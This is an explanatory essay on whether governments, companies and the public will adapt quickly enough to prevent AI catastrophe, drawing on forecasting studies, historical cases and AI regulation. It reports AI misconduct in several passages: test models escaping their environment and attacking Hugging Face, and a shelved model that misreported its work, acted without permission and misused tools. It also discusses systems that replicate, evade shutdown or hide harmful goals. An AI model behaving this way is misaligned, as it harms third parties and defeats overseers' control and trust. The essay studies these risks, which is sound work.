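# Will societies and institutions adapt fast enough to head off AI catastrophe?

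## What do skeptical and concerned forecasters expect society to do?

The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how capable AI systems become and how people respond. Governments can restrict a dangerous system, companies can decline to release it, and the public can press for either. Some people who think a catastrophe is unlikely expect these responses to come in time. Some who are more concerned expect them to come too late, be too weak, or be undermined by AI itself.

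Researchers distinguish two kinds of response. Capability control means limiting which AI systems developers build, what the systems can do, or who can obtain them. Societal adaptation means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given degree. Both aim to prevent disasters, the worst of which is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could prompt people to act.

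### Two studies of the disagreement

From June through October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. The experts specialized in AI or other fields relevant to threats to humanity. The institute designed the incentives to reward both accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

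In the forecasting tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. Forecasters gave society's response as one of several reasons for a low forecast, but it was not the main one.

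The institute returned to the disagreement about AI in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" experts, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned expert spent 31. Members of the two groups met in pairs for video calls every two weeks, tried to summarize each other's views, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk.

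By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned experts' had fallen from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

Six concerned experts lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited policy responses. GPT-4 had just come out that spring, and regulators and the public had begun to react. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, admitted leaving regulation almost entirely out of the original estimate.

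With eleven people in a group, the median is one person's forecast, and the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues publish show whose. The fall from 25% to 20% comes from one concerned expert, who had found people taking the risk more seriously than expected. The rise from 0.10% to 0.12% comes from one skeptic, who had become less sure how AI would develop and had also come to think that AI tools might prove too useful for people to regulate them or keep them out of risky settings. Both medians therefore moved partly because the concerned expert had gained some confidence in society and the skeptic had lost a little.

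### Why the groups expect different responses

Rosenberg and colleagues list four areas where the written disagreement clustered: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how adequately society will respond.

The skeptics argued that dangerous systems will attract attention and guardrails by default, since nobody connects critical infrastructure to untested software. Kim (the participants have aliases) had come to think government regulation more likely after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and expected everyone to care more as AI grew more powerful. James argued more generally that humans "act like an immune system", so harm from AI triggers a defense against AI. James would therefore not raise the forecast of catastrophe merely because an AI did something bad, since that would also trigger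 the defense. On this view, the concerned experts make the common mistake of underestimating how far people will act to avoid a disaster they can see coming, which the researcher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias.

James also described a "warning paradox", in which the more safety researchers worry, the more work goes into safety and the lower the risk becomes. James's forecast was low partly because the researchers' forecasts were high. The researchers, in turn, might have given high forecasts partly because people like James were relaxed. James conceded that the argument awkwardly left an outsider more confident than the researchers themselves that their research would succeed.

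The skeptics' list also includes the claim that governments usually regulate effectively, but it has little support in the record of the discussions. The only remark quoted for it is from a moderator, who told a concerned expert that regulators had slowed self-driving cars and would clamp down on AI after a warning shot.

The concerned experts replied with arguments from history and incentives. Riley pointed to near misses with nuclear weapons and a poor record on climate change despite widespread alarm, but granted that efforts against nuclear proliferation had had some effect. Riley also observed that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. They also argued that a company will take a small risk of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of getting rich, because it keeps the wealth while everyone shares the catastrophe. By this argument, its competitors reason the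 same way, and only coordination among them, or a government that imposes it, can stop them from taking the gamble. Vincent added that models would soon reach less responsible developers, who would be harder to coordinate.

The two sides are closer here than they sound, because an immune response and regulation that follows incidents both begin after some harm has occurred. They differ on whether the first serious harm will be small enough, and early enough, to leave time to react. The groups' forecasts fit this reading. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2450, while the median concerned expert expected this in 2045. The skeptics' date would give society about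 four centuries to adjust, which would leave time for many slow and clumsy responses.

A difference in method widens the gap. Teshi, a concerned expert, noticed that skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list what must go right for it to survive. If catastrophe requires four independent steps to go wrong, each with even odds, its probability is 1/16, or about 6%. If survival requires all four to go right, the probability of catastrophe is 15/16, or about 94%. Two people who agree on how reliable institutions are could thus still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, if one treats a good response as one of many ways to prevent it and the other as one of many conditions for survival.

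Skeptics also gave society's response to AI more weight than the concerned experts did. In a survey after the project, some skeptics named human reactions to AI as their main disagreement with the other side. Blake thought people had a much stronger instinct for collective self-preservation than the concerned experts allowed. None of the concerned experts named policy responses as their main disagreement.

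### Forecasts of specific responses

If skeptics simply trusted governments and concerned experts did not, skeptics should give higher odds to regulation. Their forecasts do not follow that pattern.

For each candidate crux, participants gave the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens, P(U|C). Rosenberg and colleagues combined these with the person's overall forecast, P(U), to calculate the risk if the event does not happen:

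P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Riley, for example, put the overall risk at 30%. Riley saw a 55% chance that, by the end of 2030, evaluators would find that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If evaluators did find this, Riley would put the risk at 35%. If they did not, the formula gives a risk of 23.9%.

Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four of them. The table gives group medians for events by 2030.

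| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | Skeptics' risk if it happens / if not | Concerned experts' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government carries out at least 5 of 12 listed AI policy ideas | 1 hour | 50% | 36% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 18% / 28% |
| At least 4 of the same 12 ideas take effect | 10 minutes | 15% | 65% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% / 23% |
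| US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 10 minutes | 10% | 80% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% |
| An AI safety body includes the US and China | 10 minutes | 15% | 25% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 17% / 22% |
| Enforced international pause of at least 6 months | 10 minutes | 3% | 5% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 9% / 22% |

On the hour-long question about regulation, the skeptics were more hopeful than the concerned experts, at 50% against 36%. On required testing they were much less hopeful, at 10% against 80%. The answers to the two questions about a list of policies drawn up by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy are harder to reconcile. Four policies are easier to achieve than five, yet the skeptics gave 15% to four and 50% to five. The concerned experts gave 65% to four and 36% to five. Small differences in wording cannot account for this. Neither group had a settled view of what Washington would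 do, and the forecasts probably depended heavily on how long people thought and on who answered, since not everyone answered every short question.

Most of the concerned experts expected a testing requirement, but their median risk would be 21% with or without it (right-hand columns). Their median would be 9% if a six-month pause happened and 22% if it didn't, but they gave a pause only a 5% chance. They were therefore pessimistic about how strong a measure governments would accept. The skeptics' optimism doesn't depend on drastic intervention, because they thought a pause was even less likely and would have almost no effect on a risk they already considered tiny.

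Most participants seem to have made these conditional forecasts by asking what else would be true of a world in which the event had occurred, so the forecasts are not estimates of how well a policy works. One question was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system of their own after it had sought power, for instance by taking over a bank account or spreading copies of itself. Disabling the system is a protective response, but the concerned experts' median risk would be 30% if this happened and 18% if it did not, presumably because the event would mean that a power-seeking system existed. A strict law could also indicate higher risk, if only frightening events could have got it passed.

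The clearest sign that skeptics expect restraint comes from a separate survey on outcomes by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that someone would develop powerful AI but that it would not be widely deployed, while the median concerned expert gave 4%. However, the question allowed for coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs "or some other reason", so it is unclear how much of the 20.4% reflects deliberate choice. Limited deployment because of high costs would not be evidence that institutions had adapted.

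Skeptics also expected humanity to cope better after a disaster than the concerned experts did. The skeptics' median for AI killing more than 60% of people within five years was 1%, about ten times their median for an existential catastrophe. The concerned experts' medians were 32% and 25% (the starting median), so they expected most disasters on that scale to be existential catastrophes. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the skeptics' gap may be wider because humanity could respond successfully to an extreme catastrophe and because people in remote places would be hard to reach.

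Learning whether new laws had passed by 2030 would do little to bring the two groups together. Learning whether five of Muehlhauser's policies had passed would leave a typical pair of skeptical and concerned forecasters about as far apart as before. According to the ten-minute forecasts, learning whether four had passed would push them roughly 7% further apart. The best crux in the study, the evaluators' question that Riley answered, would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

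### Forecasts after a warning shot

The immune-system argument implies that a first disaster caused by AI should make a second, larger one less likely. One crux that tests this almost directly is whether, by 2030, AI would cause an event that killed at least 10,000 people or did at least $1 billion of damage within three days, and then, within three years, another that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $10 billion of damage.

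Skeptics gave this about a 0.2% chance. If it happened, their median risk of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.10% to 1.3% in the hour-long version of the question, one of the largest increases they reported for any event. Rosenberg and colleagues' explanation is that skeptics would have been wrong about both how dangerous AI was and how well society would react. Blake made the same distinction in discussion, saying that a single limited warning shot might lower the risk by raising the alarm, but that harm that continued or escalated would be a reason to worry more.

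The concerned experts associated the two escalating mass-casualty disasters with higher risk after ten minutes' thought, but with lower risk after an hour's. After ten minutes, their median risk was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they did not. After an hour, it was 17% if they happened and 23% if they did not.

That result could be reasonable, because two such disasters would affect the estimated risk in opposite directions. They would raise it by showing that AI was dangerous and badly controlled. They would lower it by frightening governments into action and showing that humanity had survived an encounter with a dangerous system. The concerned experts raised both sides of this when they discussed the evaluators' question. Riley thought that a finding of dangerous abilities would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that powerful AI was coming sooner,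 and could not say which effect would be larger. People may recognize the danger within ten minutes but need an hour to think about how society would react.

That account is a guess, and there are more mundane explanations. One is that the moderators added clarifications to the hour-long version, including that a fall in a company's market value would not count as damage. Opinions also varied widely. After an hour, one concerned expert put the risk following such disasters at 90% and another put it at 6%. In so small a group, the median can reverse direction if one or two people near the middle change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the reversal as a reason to doubt that the conditional forecasts are robust. They found a related inconsistency in the forecasts about policy. Concerned experts mostly said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then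 cut their estimates substantially when policymakers started paying attention.

### How the forecasters have scored since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and domain experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

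The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-run risk from AI. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The skeptics were confident partly because they thought society would have time to adapt, but AI has advanced faster than most of them predicted. Still, a forecaster can misjudge the speed of a technology and be right about how people will react to it. None of the resolved questions measured how governments respond to AI. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress.

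The climate questions come closest to testing adaptation, because societies have known about the danger for decades. Both groups overestimated progress. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Green hydrogen also cost far more than either group had forecast, and superforecasters were again closer. These questions concern the cost and scale of two technologies, so they are weak evidence about institutions, but they don't support the idea that superforecasters are the group that overrates society's ability to respond. The scores also cover only the tournament. The institute recruited the concerned experts of 2023 separately, and both camps' forecasts about regulation, testing and warning shots run until 2030.

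## Do people act on warnings before it is too late?

Until those forecasts resolve, the best evidence on whether people act in time is how they have dealt with earlier dangers. Writers disagree about what that record implies for AI.

### Sleepwalk bias

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) gave several examples of forecasters who underestimated people's efforts to avoid disaster. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Later writers predicted the world would run out of vital resources. In the 1990s many people expected computers that stored years as two digits to fail on January 1, 2000 (the "Y2K" problem). Schubert thought most of these dangers were real and caused little harm because people worked to avert them.

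He gave two reasons for the error. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and forecasters blur predictions and warnings. A prediction is what someone would bet on after allowing for everyone's reactions, while a warning is a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. "AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone" could be either, and someone who means it as a warning might bet on a much lower figure. People also have a motive to blur the two, because a flat prediction of disaster is more likely to prompt the work that prevents it. A warning that begins "if nobody acts" alarms few people, since everyone knows that some action will follow.

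James's warning paradox works the same way, but accurate forecasting is still possible. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving separate forecasts for a world that responds and a world that does not. A reader of that essay pointed out that a single forecast can also work if the forecaster allows for its effect. Suppose the risk is 40% if forecasters announce 0%, and falls steadily to 10% if they announce 100%. If they announce a probability p, the actual risk is 0.4 − 0.3p, which equals p at about 31%, so a forecast of 31% would be accurate.

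Schubert's readers answered with examples of disasters that people had failed to stop. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders assumed that the authorities had learned to prevent recessions. Schubert replied that he had never claimed people always act. The bias is one reason to think that forecasts of disaster are too pessimistic, but other reasons could outweigh it. He also asked whether the examples showed that observers had wrongly expected people to act, which would be evidence of the opposite bias, or only that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster.

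Neither list of examples shows how common the bias is, because each side picked its own examples. One reader suggested collecting a representative sample of past warnings, but nobody in the discussion had one. Even the Y2K example is uncertain, because Italy and some other countries prepared much less than the United States and also had few failures. People may have overstated the danger.

After reading the comments, Schubert added a list that is more useful for thinking about AI. He expected people to be more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if it arrives too fast, if they cannot tell whether it is coming, if voters have more pressing concerns, if conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation, or if the problem is technically harder than it first seemed. He suggested that the second condition might apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual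 work at least as well as people. Someone can therefore accept that forecasters usually underrate society's response and still expect AI to be an exception.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used a 1968 experiment to explain why people might do nothing even when they can see signs of danger (*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, 2017). The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley piped smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

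If three students each had a 75% chance of responding and ignored the others, at least one would respond about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so each student acts calm while glancing at the others, who are also acting calm. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge: everyone knows there may be a fire, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people who leave when it rings don't risk looking foolish.

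Yudkowsky thought that AI would produce warning signs, but that there would be no time before the end when people could call for urgent action without fear of embarrassment. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother achieved it two years later. People can also explain away impressive results. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that chess required less general intelligence than many had supposed. Leading researchers had named signs that would convince them artificial general intelligence was near, such as knowing how to build it with their current tools, but those signs would appear only when it was almost finished.

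Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even fires rarely have alarms of this kind. She described a filmed rerun of the experiment. This time a fire alarm rang as well, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She guessed that alarms help mostly by alerting people who haven't noticed a fire, such as people who are asleep. Alarms also give people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgment, such as an order from a university. She also questioned the lesson of the original experiment, because the smoke was harmless and the groups that stayed were right that they were in no danger.

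In Grace's account, a group usually becomes concerned gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, a third gets up to look, and each step makes the next less embarrassing. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, grew this way in the 1970s. A few scientists worried about certain experiments, others opposed them until the end, and the result was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on safety rules. By contrast, the bombing of Hiroshima was about as clear as a signal can be, but it did not settle what people should do next.

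Grace accepted that embarrassment slows people down, and she was not confident that gradual escalation would be enough for AI. A reader of *Beyond fire alarms* objected that Yudkowsky's problem is worse if natural alarms are rare, because people will lack common knowledge unless somebody pays to create it. Fire alarms are themselves an invention, and Grace had partly anticipated the objection by suggesting that people write cautious rules long before an emergency, when doing so doesn't make them look afraid.

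Events since then support Grace's view of embarrassment. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm. When AI systems reached that standard, people still disagreed about how close AGI was, but concern grew anyway. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Evidently, people can now call for a slowdown without looking foolish. Yudkowsky's point about timing is harder to dismiss. People who agree that a danger exists can still disagree about whether it is two years away or twenty, and so about how much they should give up to avoid it.

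### Ozone, biological weapons and COVID-19

The protection of the ozone layer is a clear success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in 1976, and several countries restricted CFCs in spray cans. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and took effect in 1989. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

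Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, which supports Grace's view that people can act on ambiguous evidence. But CFCs were unusually easy to control. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to profit from selling substitutes, which let consumers keep their refrigerators. The damage built up over decades, so a treaty thirteen years after the first warning still came in time. The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no safer product to sell that does the same job.

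Governments also agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992. The ban had some value, since most countries appear to have obeyed it. But the accident, which should have exposed the Soviet program, did little to stop it because the Soviet government controlled the evidence.

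COVID-19 is the most recent of the three cases, and writers on AI have argued about it the most. Krakovna (2020) used it in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* to test the idea that society will cope if AI advances gradually (a "slow takeoff"). Gradual progress should give people time to learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Governments had all these opportunities with COVID-19 and made poor use of them. After SARS, they did not prepare well for another coronavirus. Many did not stock up on protective equipment or tests in February 2020, and in March some commentators were still comparing the disease to flu. Krakovna doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first.

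Some readers thought the pandemic was a better analogy for a sudden takeoff. Most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if AI gave them years. Krakovna partly agreed, replying that the response in 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation before 2020 was most relevant to a slow one. That lack of preparation is more worrying for AI, since governments had years to prepare for epidemics, a familiar danger.

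The Covid-19 vaccine is the best evidence on the other side. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2. Researchers could work that quickly because they had spent years studying coronaviruses and mRNA, the molecule the vaccine is based on. People improvised badly, however, where they lacked stocks of masks and tests.

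Preparation for the next pandemic has been mixed. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a pandemic agreement. The agreement left one of the hardest questions to an annex: how countries should share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects, although an mRNA vaccine had been among the great successes of the Covid-19 response. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

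### What a warning shot needs in order to work

These cases suggest that a warning shot will reduce the risk from AI only if outsiders can see it, they attribute it to AI, it comes early enough, and somebody has a remedy ready. The Sverdlovsk leak failed as a warning because people attributed it to the wrong cause, and a company could likewise blame an AI accident on a careless user or an ordinary hacker. A warning comes early enough if people have time to establish the cause, agree on a response and carry it out before irreversible harm occurs. Governments took 28 months to sign a treaty after the report of the ozone hole, and that was soon enough. Where COVID-19 cases doubled every three days in early 2020, a month's delay allowed them to multiply about a thousandfold.

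The ozone negotiators had substitutes, and the vaccine developers had earlier research. The equivalent for AI might be a tested way of shutting a system down, or an agreed rule for stopping work. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes the option of halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Governments might not have time to negotiate such a rule after an accident.

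An incident in July 2026 met some of these conditions. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its models were responsible. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* that OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. The attack was visible, its immediate harm was limited, and it came before anything irreversible had happened. But Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible, and identifying the developer might have taken much longer if it had been less willing to come forward.

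MIRI doubts that society can rely on warnings like this. After two decades focused on technical research, MIRI (2025) said it had turned to raising an alarm about the race to build AI smarter than humans. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) uses the board game Go to show how abruptly AI can improve. In about a year, AI went from losing to every human professional to beating the best of them. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed all human players in three days. If AI became able to escape human control that suddenly, the first serious accident could leave people no chance to respond. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also worry that a warning shot could prompt the wrong response, such as a frightened government racing to build more powerful AI before its rivals do. The cuts to mRNA research show that people can even turn against a remedy that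 worked.

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence against MIRI's first concern. Unlike a Go program, which either wins or loses, general-purpose systems can misbehave in many minor ways before they are able to do anything irreversible, and some already have. Repeated incidents also help with the second concern, because people can respond badly to one warning and better to the next. Suppose a warning shot has a 70% chance of meeting each of the four conditions. It would meet all four only about 24% of the time. If there were five such incidents and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would meet all four is about 75%.

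However, the responses would probably not succeed or fail independently, because the same rivalry or lack of a remedy could defeat them all. Minor incidents might also lead people to think that AI accidents are tolerable. And a sufficiently capable system could hide harmful goals until nobody could stop it, in which case the earlier incidents would all have come from systems too weak to hide theirs. A long series of warnings makes a good response more likely, but mainly to the dangers that the warnings reveal.

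### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also look for danger before it causes harm. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model had fallen short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help, but did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how closely a model follows what people want. The model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

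This is close to the kind of alarm that Grace thought people could build. OpenAI's researchers had test results and a standard to compare them with, so they could object to the release without relying on their own fear. The company then gave up a planned product before it harmed any customers. We would not expect this from a simple form of the concerned experts' argument that competition will push companies to gamble.

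The decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving, including OpenAI's own at Hugging Face, so it is hard to know what the tests would have achieved without those reports. Zeff called the decision a rare case for a major developer. OpenAI also gave up fairly little. It could go on selling its existing models, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) noted in *AI #195*. Giving up a lead over competitors for several years would be much harder.

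OpenAI also ran the tests and decided what counted as passing. A model that was better at deception might have passed them. Withholding a model from customers does not remove the danger of using it inside the company, and OpenAI expected its next models to be even more capable. The case is good evidence that a leading developer will delay a product when its own tests find a clear fault, but much weaker evidence that it would stop if the fault were ambiguous and a rival were about to release something just as powerful.

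## Can governments keep up with AI?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra quickly because it ran the tests and made the decision itself. A government that wants to stop a dangerous model usually needs a law, detailed rules, and staff who understand the technology well enough to enforce them. Putting these in place can take years, and some people doubt that governments can ever do it fast enough to keep up with AI.

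### Why law lags behind technology

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the pacing problem, the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor, saw two causes. First, legislators write laws as if science and technology will not change. In 1958, for example, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996. Second, legal institutions have become slower. Regulators must produce more and more analysis to survive court challenges, and legislatures often return to a subject only after a crisis. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the judges remarked that they were ruling on conduct from six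 years earlier, a very long time in the computer industry.

Faster lawmaking would solve only part of the problem. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma: while a technology is new enough to control easily, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and once the harms are clear, so many people depend on it that control is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised people to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, because small mistakes are easier to undo. AI companies have mostly done the opposite, building vast data centers that will pay for themselves only if people use much more AI.

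The European Union's AI Act ran into both problems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 with rules based mainly on an AI system's purpose. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later, so the EU's member states and Parliament had to add one. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

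| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the final text |
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply (originally August 2026) |
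| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI in 2026, partly because companies still lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first one only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU gained time without fixing what she sees as the Act's real fault, that it demands too much.

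The postponement matters less for catastrophic risk because it did not delay the rules for developers of the most capable models. Even so, the Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after the proposal.

### Acting without a new law

Governments don't always need new laws. Hugging Face could go straight to the police when OpenAI's models attacked it, because hacking was already a crime. But existing law mostly deals with harm after it has happened, and hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove if no person chose the attack. The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that existing legislation gives some protection but is insufficient for AI.

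Marchant's answer is "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that governments cannot directly enforce. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows agreed standards. Courts can also hold companies liable for ignoring an established code, and insurers can refuse to cover them. But when he and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programs for AI, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. Marchant also admits that guidelines are weakest where following them would reduce profits, as delaying a powerful model would.

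Legislators can also make binding law more flexible by writing broad principles instead of detailed rules, requiring periodic reviews, or giving a law an expiry date. The EU has partly done this for general-purpose models. By October 2026 it had not even requested technical standards for them, but developers could use its code of practice in the meantime.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, is more optimistic than Collingridge about regulators' record. Regulators did clean up cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. With nuclear power, they could not wait to learn from accidents, so they required several layers of protection. This approach worked because there were few plants, competent organizations ran them, and almost everyone agreed that strict control was necessary. The article counts catching up late as success only if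 the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible, and it lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because they are broad and poorly defined.

The most advanced AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies build it in a few very large facilities. But there is no agreement that AI needs strict control, as there is for nuclear power, and that agreement may be harder to achieve than concentrated production.

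### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Some technologies might be too dangerous for ordinary government to handle even if it acted promptly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are technologies that do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than special care, and that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

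Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it. Governments could have banned glass, but they would never have found all of it, and some people would have used the bomb for extortion or revenge, or just to see what happened.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

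- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate on global problems, especially when their security is at stake.
- People have very different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

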